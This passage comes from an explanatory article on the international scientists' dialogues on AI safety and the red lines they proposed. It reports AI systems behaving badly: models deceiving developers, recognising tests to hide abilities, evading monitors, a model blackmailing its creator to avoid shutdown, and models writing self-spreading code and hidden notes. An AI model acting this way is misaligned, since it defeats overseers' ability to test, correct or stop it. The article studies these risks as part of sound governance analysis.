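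Concordia AI counted 24 signatories, 11 of whom had also signed at Ditchley, including all four conveners. Thirteen of the 24 came from mainland China, compared with four of the 19 at Ditchley, so the text is harder to dismiss as a Western document with a few Chinese names on it.

Two of the new Chinese signatories had experience of government rather than of building AI. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Both were well placed to bring the list to the Chinese government's attention.

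The company signatories were a bigger change. Several people who signed in Beijing would have to carry out the demands on developers themselves, which was true of almost nobody who signed at Ditchley. They included Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Concordia AI found these two signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concerns about frontier AI risks. Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI company RealAI, and the technology investor Edward Tian also signed.

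But the statement is not binding, and Concordia AI pointed out that Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete safety measure. The signatories still included no employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, the companies with the most advanced models at the time.

Geoffrey Hinton was the most famous new signatory. FAR.AI's announcement places him at the event, but *Geoffrey Hinton’s first China visit*, by Liang and Chen, describes a trip in July 2025, so he probably took part by video or only signed the text.

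### The five lines

The signatories worded the red lines in different ways, which affects how each could be tested. For replication, cyberattacks and deception, a system must not have the ability, while for power seeking, it must not engage in the behavior. The line on weapons concerns a system's effect on people, so testers can measure it only by studying people. FAR.AI's summary describes power seeking as an ability too, which would make that line much stricter, since many systems could seek power if told to.

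The signatories did not attach a test or a threshold to any of the lines.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. A tester could put a model in a sealed network with a second computer and see whether the model finds its own weights, moves them to that computer, starts the copy and keeps it running.

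The result would depend heavily on the setting. A model whose weights are already on the machine might need only a few commands to copy them. Getting the weights out of a guarded data centre and paying for chips to run them on is much harder. Many ordinary models with access to a command line could breach a red line that covers the easy task. If the line covers only the hard one, a developer could stay on the right side by improving its security, without changing the model.

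The "and" in "approval and assistance" is ambiguous too. Suppose an engineer tells a model to train its successor, and the model does all the work. The model had approval but no assistance. It has crossed the line if people must both approve and help, but the line could also be read as ruling out only systems that need neither. It is also unclear whether a manager must approve each new model or could approve a thousand in advance.

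**Power seeking.** No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A tester could ask a model to book meeting rooms, leave an administrator's password where the model will find it, and watch whether it gives itself more access than the job needs. This would catch a clumsy attempt. But "unduly" depends on how much power is appropriate, and nobody has agreed on that. A successful trading program, for example, controls more money over time, as its owner wants.

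This line also does little to prevent obedient systems from weakening existing institutions, a danger the scientists had raised at Ditchley, because in that case the power goes to whoever owns the system.

**Assisting weapon development.** A system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Testers could give two groups a harmless task that needs similar skills, let one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare the results. If 4% succeed with the search engine and 8% with the model, a regulator could call the increase substantial because the success rate doubled, or trivial because it rose by only four percentage points.

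The choice of comparison matters even more. If the second group may use last year's model, each new model might add only a little, and many small additions could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the line.

The same line also covers violations of "the biological or chemical weapons convention", but the wording is unclear about whether the violator is the AI system or its user. Treaties bind states, so strictly speaking only a government could violate one. The signatories presumably wanted to include making and storing such weapons, which the conventions prohibit. They added nothing similar for nuclear weapons, so helping someone design a bomb would cross the line, but helping them enrich uranium might not.

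**Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This is probably the easiest line to test, because a tester can build a replica of a company's network, run the model in it and see how far it gets without help. Someone then has to estimate what the attack would have cost and judge whether that loss is serious, since losing $1 million could close a small business but would hardly affect a large bank. It is also unclear whether an attack counts as autonomous if a person picks the target and the model does everything else.

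The harm also depends on how well the victim is defended. A commenter on Slashdot (2024) objected that promises between countries will not stop malicious people, and that the right response is to build systems that can withstand such attacks. Better defences would bring some models back within the line without any change to the models. The line also has a drawback, because security firms want models that can break into networks so that they can find the weak points first.

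**Deception.** A system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it would or could cross one of the other lines. This protects the tests for those lines. It covers only this kind of deception, so a chatbot that flatters its users or lies to them about the weather does not cross it.

A tester could tell a model that a high score on a hacking test will lead to restrictions, then compare the result with its score without the warning. An unexplained drop would suggest that the model is hiding something. But the best deceivers would recognize this test too, and pass it. Testers can only catch systems that deceive badly, and a system that they catch half the time is arguably not deceiving them "consistently". Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system is honest.

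Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). The vague wording probably helped, because two people can both oppose "serious" losses and "undue" power while disagreeing about how much is too much.

### How governments would enforce the lines

In October 2023 the scientists wanted registration for models above a capability threshold. In Beijing they proposed extending it to training runs and letting governments set the threshold by computing power, which would remove the need to guess what an untrained model will be able to do. The signatories wanted registration to start immediately and to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

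Under the most original proposal, countries would align their rules with global standards, and their access to global markets would depend on the result of an international audit of those rules. If a country let its developers skip the replication tests, for example, the auditors would report this and other countries would stop buying its AI products until it changed the law. Developers there would then have a commercial reason to want stricter rules.

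The signatories were optimistic in thinking this would "effectively" prevent dangerous systems. American and Chinese developers have large home markets, and a company that builds a system only for its own use needs no customers. A government could also use a failed audit as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors. The idea would work best on smaller countries that depend on exports, but most frontier AI comes from elsewhere.

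As at Ditchley, developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines. This time the signatories specified that the evidence could be "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A proof would be conclusive if its assumptions held, but someone would first have to define something like undue influence mathematically. Because the signatories wrote "or", a developer could rely on evaluations alone, which are much weaker evidence than a proof.

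They also wanted good tests for every red line before there was a "meaningful risk" of a system crossing it. They wanted much of the testing automated, under human supervision, so that it could keep up with development.

The signatories' other requests were more familiar. They wanted multilateral institutions that could enforce the lines and share the benefits of AGI, visiting researcher programmes, and, again, a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In a roundtable published on 26 March and summarised by AI Safety in China, HongJiang Zhang personally supported a lower minimum of 10 or 15%, even though he cited the nuclear power equipment industry as spending 95% of its research costs on safety.

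The Beijing statement omits the 2023 statement's duty to shut down a system that crosses a line. The registration "levers" are the closest it comes. A government that wanted a complete rule would have to combine the 2024 list of red lines with the 2023 shutdown duty, because neither statement contains both. The participants may have taken the shutdown duty for granted, or some of the new signatories may have disliked it. The organisers did not explain the change in their announcement.

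### The meeting with officials and executives

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI wrote that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement" and that the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation. It did not name or quote any of the officials, and as an organiser it had an interest in reporting a warm reception.

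The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* supports part of this account. It reported the following week that Chinese officials had taken part, and interpreted this as "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". It did not name the officials either, or mention any enthusiasm. The interpretation is plausible, since officials would be unlikely to attend a meeting with foreign scientists in Beijing if their superiors objected, but listening to a presentation commits them to very little. The newspaper also did not say how it knew they were there, so both accounts may come from the organisers.

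Two weeks later, on 24 March, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley Park, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum. He acknowledged that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech. It is unclear whether Wu had met the scientists.

Two of the signatories also argued for international limits in public. Xue Lan told the magazine China Newsweek on 19 March that countries could agree on "bottom lines" for AI safety, much as they have global rules for civil aviation, and leave the risks of everyday use to national governments. HongJiang Zhang, speaking at the same forum as Wu, called for cooperation to keep AI from crossing certain red lines. Concordia AI thought these were probably the strongest public statements on AI safety that either man had made. Their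 remarks show that prominent Chinese experts were willing to defend the idea at home, which is better evidence of how the statement was received than the enthusiasm of unnamed officials.

### Whether any system has crossed a line

No government or international body seems to have declared that an AI system has crossed one of the Beijing lines. The signatories did not assign anyone to make that judgment, and the wording is loose enough that two honest investigators could disagree about the same system.

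The evidence bears most directly on deception. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a meeting in Geneva that "highly concerning tests" had shown that frontier models can deceive people and understand when they are being tested (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). A model that can recognise a test could hide a dangerous ability by behaving differently during it.

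The deception line requires more than this. A system has to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other red lines. Testers noticed at least some of the deception Bengio described, since they reported it, but successful deception would not appear in anyone's results. The signatories had wanted reliable tests before there was a meaningful risk of a breach, and for deception that risk arguably already exists.

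Participants in the dialogues had become more worried by July 2025. In *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a Chinese news report on the Shanghai round, 古 (2025) writes that they feared smarter systems could escape human control because there was already evidence of systems deceiving their developers.

Automated research makes the red line on self-improvement harder to apply. Anthropic says its model Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, Business Today reported. If people approve this work and help with it, the company has not crossed the line. But their help could gradually shrink until approval is a formality, and there may be no clear day on which the system crossed the line.

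Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that people might misuse AI to develop biological weapons, and asked for agreements to ban this, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He did not claim that a model had already crossed the red line on weapons.

A formal finding would probably be easiest on cyberattacks, because testers can watch a model attack a replica network from start to finish. Someone would still have to decide how much damage counts as serious.

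### From Beijing to the United Nations

In May 2024 Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the AI Seoul Summit that international consensus on red lines was urgently needed. Participants in the third dialogue, in Venice that September, discussed how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Participants in the Shanghai dialogue in 2025 called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

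The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement as exploring a concept similar to its own "behavioural red lines". The Forum's examples were unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction, all close to items on the Beijing list. It also distinguished harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by AI systems. Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing statement, wanted limits on people as well. In a paper on red lines and existential risk, Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose constraints on advanced AI and on the "related AI actors".

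The idea reached its largest audience in September 2025, when more than 200 people signed a "Global Call for AI Red Lines", asking governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its backers presented it at the UN General Assembly. Hinton signed, as did three of the four conveners of the Ditchley meeting: Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that other signatories had worked or were working for Baidu, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, so the appeal, unlike the Beijing statement, had support from inside Western companies.

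The appeal was less specific than the Beijing list, however. Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian report, notes that the appeal contained no concrete rules and left the exact limits to governments. Its examples included using AI to launch nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that people cannot stop. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* adds self-replication and impersonating a human being. Only self-replication is clearly on the Beijing list. Several of the other examples concern how people or governments use AI, while the Beijing list is mostly about what AI systems do.

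The proposed mechanisms are more similar. The appeal's organisers wanted a clear list of prohibitions, independent verification and an international body to supervise compliance, and the Beijing statement has some version of each. Some influence is likely, since several of the same people were behind both texts, though these are also the obvious parts of any such agreement.

One of the examples already had some official backing. Mezha points out that the United States had committed under President Biden to keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. A general agreement looked much less likely a year later. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

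Late in 2026, shortly before the appeal's deadline, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to make market access conditional on accepting a set of security principles, which is close to what the scientists had proposed in Beijing. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for less, calling on governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing the risks.

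## Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025 and London 2026

In Beijing the scientists listed things that an AI system must never do, but governments had no good way to check whether developers in other countries were complying. Participants in the dialogues worked on that problem in Venice six months later and returned to it in Shanghai in 2025. In London in 2026 they mostly put it aside, because attacks by criminals and terrorists using AI seemed more urgent.

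### Venice and the "global public good"

The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute hosted the third round at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. According to IDAIS, the first day covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes (state bodies that test AI models), verification and international governance. On the second day, the scientists presented their statement to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

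In October 2023 the scientists mentioned only in passing that AI safety was a "global public good". In Venice they put the phrase in the title of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The Chinese version used the literal equivalent, 全球公共产品, where the 2023 Chinese version had used a phrase meaning "common interest". The signatories asked states to "carve out AI safety" as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over more capable AI.

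The term fits some kinds of safety work better than others. If a laboratory publishes a good method for detecting deception, every country can use it, so sharing the cost makes sense. But preventing an accident depends on the least careful developer. If nine countries enforce strict rules and a tenth has none, all ten are at risk, however much money they have pooled. The Venice proposals therefore include common rules as well as common funds.

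Chinese officials use a similar phrase mainly to argue for giving more countries access to AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI itself should be an international public good. A scientist and an official could therefore both call AI a "public good" and want quite different policies.

### Planning for an emergency

The Venice signatories wanted every state to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure each state adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure of information about models, and tripwires. A tripwire is a warning sign, agreed in advance, that triggers a response.

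Suppose the authorities agree that a model copying itself to a rented server without instructions is a tripwire. A developer in Shenzhen notices its model doing this on a Sunday night and tells the authority in Beijing. Under the contingency plan, that authority must alert its counterparts in Washington and London within six hours and describe how to recognise the copy, so that cloud companies in all three countries can search for it. Without a plan, officials in Beijing would have to decide that night whether to admit to a rival that a Chinese company had lost control of its model, and they might well wait until Monday.

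The signatories did not set a deadline like this or propose specific tripwires. They said states should agree on the measures regardless of when advanced AI arrives, which was sensible because people who disagree about whether it is five or fifty years away can still agree on whom to contact.

In October 2023 the scientists asked only for an "international coordination process". The body proposed in Venice could eventually set verification standards, backed by conditional market access, an idea from the Beijing meeting. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. This goes further than the October 2023 statement, which would have let developers build such a model but required its termination if it crossed a red line.

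However, the duty to terminate every copy did not reappear. The closest provision in the Venice statement is an automatic check that safely shuts down a model when someone runs it outside the conditions it was approved for. Such a check might switch off a medical chatbot that someone has connected to a power station, but it would not affect other copies.

### Safety cases

At Ditchley Park, the Venice signatories had left open what a developer must do to show that a system will not cross a red line. Their answer in Venice was a "safety assurance framework". They proposed early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. If the red line is a model copying itself without help, the threshold might be the ability to find its own weights and rent a server, even if the model cannot yet get the copy running.

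Developers would have to submit a safety case before releasing any model above the threshold, while models below it would need only limited testing. The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would "convince the scientific community that their system design is safe", and noted that other safety-critical fields of engineering already use such analyses. Independent auditors would get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model any further.

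On testing, the Venice statement is stricter than the Beijing statement, under which a developer could have relied on test results alone. Its signatories wrote that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, which is not enough to guarantee that an advanced system is safe.

A simplified example shows the appeal of a safety case and its main weakness. A developer wants to show that its model will not escape during the next year. It estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the model tries, a 1 in 100 chance that the monitoring software misses the attempt, and a 1 in 10 chance that the network's barriers then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 100,000. An auditor can examine each number separately.

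But the multiplication works only if the monitor is as good at catching this model as it is on average. A model that tries to escape may also be able to evade the monitor. If the monitor misses half of such attempts, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000. The first number is also very hard to estimate, because nobody has a long record of similar models to learn from, as engineers do with bridges or aircraft.

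It is also unclear when the scientific community would count as convinced. Some researchers think current methods can never establish the safety of a very capable model, and others think the danger is slight, so a regulator could find experts to support almost any decision.

The signatories also wanted checks to continue after release, partly because AI systems will increasingly interact with one another in ways that are hard to predict in a laboratory. They suggested giving engineers a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers have. An engineer who thought the 1 in 100 figure was invented would then be professionally obliged to object, and might have some protection for doing so.

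The Chinese version is less precise about safety cases. It translates "safety case" as both 安全案例 ("safety case") and 安全报告 ("safety report"), and a report can be much less demanding than a safety case, which is an argument that has to convince people. The main English sentence requires the safety case "prior to deploying" a model, but the matching Chinese sentence omits the timing. A later passage in both languages calls for independent audits before deployment.

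### Checking another country's claims

Safety cases don't help much internationally if governments cannot tell whether they are true. The Venice signatories therefore asked for research on ways to verify claims about AI without trusting whoever makes them. They wanted states to be able to check developers' test results and safeguards first, and perhaps later other states' claims about their large training runs.

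Suppose a Chinese developer reports that its model failed every replication test, and American officials want to confirm that the test was genuine and that the tested model is the one on sale. The developer will not hand over the weights, but it could publish a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if any weight changes. A computer that both sides have inspected could then run the test and check the fingerprint, so the Americans would learn the score without seeing the model.

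The developer could still have a second, secret model. The signatories hoped that mechanisms built into AI chips could eventually help, for instance by recording how much training a chip had done. But few governments would rely on a chip that their rival designed, so the signatories wanted countries to develop the methods together and try to break them.

Dong makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how to allow independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets, but warns that verification will not remove politics from technology.

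The Venice signatories pointed out that trusted verification methods had let states reach agreements during earlier periods of tension, probably referring to nuclear arms control. AI models are harder to count than missiles, though, because a model can be copied in an afternoon and stored on a few hard drives.

States, philanthropists and companies would pay for the research through global funds, which replaced the one-third demand on developers. Money in an outside fund is harder to relabel, because the company no longer decides what counts as safety. But without a fixed share, a company could more easily claim it had given enough.

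They also dropped any mention of open-source models, which the October 2023 statement had covered explicitly. This is a large gap because monitoring after release and automatic shutdown both assume that somebody still controls the model. They also replaced the words "existential risk" with "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity".

### Shanghai and systems that resist control

The fourth round took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. Geoffrey Hinton attended in person. According to NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), chronic back pain had long kept him from travelling, but he came because he was increasingly alarmed. 古 reported that Yoshua Bengio took part remotely.

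The participants focused on deception and loss of control. Their main claim was that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A system has the capability if it can mislead its developers when told to, and the propensity if it sometimes does so without being told. Propensity is more worrying and harder to establish, because testers have to show that they did not prompt the behaviour themselves.

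IDAIS wrote that the statement presents several examples and case studies of this behaviour, but did not name them in its summary. In May 2025, shortly before the meeting, the AI company Anthropic had reported that a new model tried to blackmail its creator after being told in a safety test that it would be shut down, according to CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. The model threatened to reveal an extramarital affair. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had also found a model trying to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later versions of itself.

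These results support the claim about capability quite well. They are weaker evidence of propensity, because the testers built the situations, and a model that uses blackmail in a scenario designed to tempt it may almost never do so in ordinary use. But developers test models in extreme situations because millions of users will eventually create some of those situations by accident. The claim holds up because the signatories were careful to limit it to "some".

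Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future, and read the change as a sign of greater urgency. Earlier statements did place loss of control in the future, but the October 2023 signatories had already described misuse as a present danger. The Shanghai participants wrote that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", but did not say that any system had already escaped. 古 also reported the Shanghai text as the first call to ensure the alignment and human control of advanced AI, but the October 2023 statement had asked for both.

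### What the Shanghai signatories asked for

The first of the Shanghai statement's three demands, safety assurance from developers, mostly continues the work done in Venice. Developers of advanced models would have to evaluate them rigorously, hire or assign people to attack them (red-teaming), and monitor them before and after release. The signatories had a particular reason to want monitoring after release, since test results mean less if models can recognise a test.

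They also wanted red lines that the world could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. The lines would cover actions AI must never take, whereas several of the Beijing lines cover abilities. Actions are easier to check in some ways. An inspector could use network records to check the rule "No system may send its weights to a computer outside the developer's control", without having to interpret a word like "unduly". But the inspector may discover the breach only after the weights have gone. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal published two months later, called in almost the same language for "clear and verifiable red lines".

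The last demand was for research on AI that is safe by design. Today's developers usually train a powerful model first and then teach it to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. A safe-by-design system would have its safety built in from the start. For example, it might be able to act only through a program that engineers have mathematically proved cannot delete files. If this worked, it would be much more reliable than a trained refusal, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose system this way that is nearly as capable as the best current models.

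During the conference, one of the hosts, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, announced related work on formally verifying code written by AI agents. It also announced SafeWork-R1, a model that the laboratory says develops its own ability to reason about safety. But the model gained this ability through extra training late in its development, which is closer to the usual method than to safety by design.

With Concordia AI, the laboratory also published a framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including deception, self-replication and cyberattacks. An accompanying report tests 18 leading models against them. The framework resembles the two-level system proposed in Venice. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already suggested warning lines and red lines at the 2024 conference, two months before the Venice meeting.

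### The meetings with officials in Shanghai

After their technical sessions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and executives from Chinese technology companies. IDAIS did not name the officials or executives, or report their replies. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps to write standards. At least one Chinese policy body therefore knew about the statement through its own staff.

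Hinton's meetings are better documented. On 24 July, during the dialogue, he met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials. Yao, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, also attended. Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Concordia AI reported that Chen also talked about combining innovation with safety governance.

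Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. The official accounts of the two meetings do not mention deception or any other specific risk. Hinton talked about loss of control in his public speeches that week, so he very likely raised it in private too. Both meetings were connected with the conference but were not formally part of the dialogue.

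### London and attackers with few resources

The fifth round met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. All four conveners of the Ditchley meeting attended. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in English and an official Chinese translation.

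The signatories forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They reasoned that frontier AI can already do coding work in hours that takes expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Anyone with access to such a system would be able to carry out attacks that used to need a government's resources, such as shutting down hospitals or an electricity grid.

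The signatories expected the biological threat to develop more slowly. In two years, they wrote, AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to beating them on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. Controlled studies had found that AI gave people substantially more help with virology protocols than the internet alone. But by mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with only some steps of the practical work. Growing a virus takes manual skill as well as knowledge, which may be why the signatories gave no date for this threat.

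The scientists had warned at Ditchley Park that AI "may soon" help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that safety filters were "easily bypassed". Two and a half years later they described safeguards as "fragile and routinely bypassed". By their account, models had become far more capable since then, but protections had hardly improved.

### Testing, delays and access

The London signatories wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. In October 2023 they had asked for independent auditors to examine models, but under the London proposal governments would do some of that work. For biology they suggested tiers of oversight, like the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and early access for officials to the riskiest models.

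Governments and developers would also agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" for this and did not think voluntary commitments were enough. During the delay, the developer would give vetted defenders early access to the model so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 unknown flaws in the software that hospitals use. Defenders get it three months early and fix 900 of them. When the model goes on general release, an attacker can still use the other 100, plus any of the 900 in hospitals that have not installed the updates. The delay helps a lot, but it helps well-run organisations most. The statement therefore also calls on governments to strengthen critical infrastructure directly and to pay for slower improvements, such as replacing old systems and rewriting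 code in programming languages that prevent common errors.

After release, developers would check the identity of people who use the most advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for misuse and protect users' privacy. Monitoring can conflict with privacy, because spotting an attack may mean reading what a customer typed. The signatories did not say who would decide which customers count as legitimate defenders. An American developer, for example, might hesitate to give a Chinese security company early access, even though Chinese hospitals run much of the same software.

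### Open weights and DNA made to order

Developers could not carry out the shutdown duty of October 2023 on copies of a model whose weights people had already downloaded. In London the signatories acknowledged that releasing a model's weights is "irreversible" and focused on what developers can do before release. Delaying the release gives defenders some time. For biology, developers would also remove the most dangerous information from the training data so that the model never learns it.

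The signatories acknowledged that this filtering alone would not be a lasting solution. A user can train the finished model on the missing material, so the signatories also asked governments to help secure the most worrying data about pathogens. An AI agent with an internet connection might also look the information up. They did not propose filtering for cyberattacks, probably because finding a flaw and fixing one take such similar skills that a filter would make the model worse at ordinary programming.

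They wanted rules on the synthesis of nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) "as an immediate priority". Some companies make these to order from a sequence that a customer sends. Screening an order means comparing it with known dangerous sequences, and usually checking who the customer is, before filling it. The signatories called for comprehensive, mandatory screening in every country that can do synthesis, since an attacker would otherwise order from whichever country had no rules.

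Screening works whatever AI model the attacker used, including one with open weights. But it compares orders with known pathogens, and the same signatories warned that AI may soon design pathogens "more dangerous than anything found in nature". A new design might not resemble any known pathogen closely enough to be flagged. The statement therefore also recommends air filtration, antiviral drugs and monitoring for outbreaks, which could help against an unknown virus.

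### From loss of control towards misuse

The October 2023, Beijing and Venice statements covered both misuse and loss of control. The Shanghai meeting was mostly about loss of control, so London was an abrupt change. The London signatories mentioned loss of control only near the end, where they said the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about it and other dangers. They did not ask for red lines, registration, shutdowns or a share of research budgets.

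The signatories gave urgency as the reason, writing that harm was "currently most acute in the cyber domain". The reason was probably also political, since the American and Chinese governments disagree about a great deal but neither wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals. The signatories asked states to recognise a "common threat" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility, whereas in October 2023 they had referred only to "leading AI nations". China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had already called for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

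The statement keeps to this common ground and contains almost nothing about attacks by governments, which seem to be the larger problem in Britain. The country's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). The centre's head named Russia, China and Iran. Chinese and Western scientists would have found it very difficult to agree on a paragraph about such attacks.

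The English and Chinese versions define a non-state actor differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A criminal gang working under contract to an intelligence agency would count only under the English definition.

Other differences look more like slips. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese wording is stronger than the English on whether some damage will happen, calling it "hard to avoid" (难以避免) where the English has "likely". It is weaker on significant damage, which "may" (可能) follow within the year.

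The change of subject does not mean the scientists had stopped worrying about loss of control. A model that can hack a hospital's network for a criminal has much of the skill it would need to escape from its developer's, so tests for one danger provide some evidence about the other. But access controls and DNA screening would do little to stop a system that acts on its own inside the company that built it.

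### The forecast in late 2026

The forecast runs until about April 2027, so in October 2026 it is too early to judge. The British figures are a useful baseline, but they are a poor test because they mostly cover the months before the London meeting, and the roughly 50 incidents not linked to states may include attacks by experienced criminals as well as beginners. A proper test would require knowing how skilled the attackers were and whether they could have carried out the attacks without AI, and victims rarely know either.

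Expert opinion has moved in the same direction. In the US National Academies news release *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) describes growing near-term threats and calls for better software, faster responses and more sharing of intelligence about attacks, which is close to what the London proposals recommend. But Galvin also says that AI can strengthen cybersecurity in the long run, given investment and coordination, and does not confirm the scientists' date.

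The forecast is easy to fulfil as worded, because access to "certain" state-level capabilities could mean a single tool, and a group can have access without attacking anyone. The separate prediction of significant damage within the year is easier to check. If it fails, the scientists could fairly argue that developers restricted access and defenders repaired their systems in time, as they had asked. That argument would be stronger if the scientists had said beforehand how much damage they expected without those measures.

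### The five rounds

Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counted five rounds in June 2026 and does not mention a sixth. The longest gap so far was more than ten months, between Venice and Shanghai. A similar gap after London would put a sixth round in early 2027.

The Venice round probably had 32 signatories. IDAIS lists 31 names and omits Ya-Qin Zhang, but he attended the meeting and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks him as a signatory. Tsinghua's reports on the London round do not give a total.

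| Round | Hosts | Main demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | FAR.AI, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation | Red lines with compulsory shutdown; a third of AI research budgets for safety | 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI | Five specific red lines | 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements, safety cases and verification research | 31 or 32 |
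| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines and safety by design | 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | No total stated |

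## What governments and critics made of the dialogues

The organisers published the October 2023 statement a day or two before the British AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The timing gave journalists a reason to write about the scientists, but the summit was a much bigger story.

### The press report and the guest list

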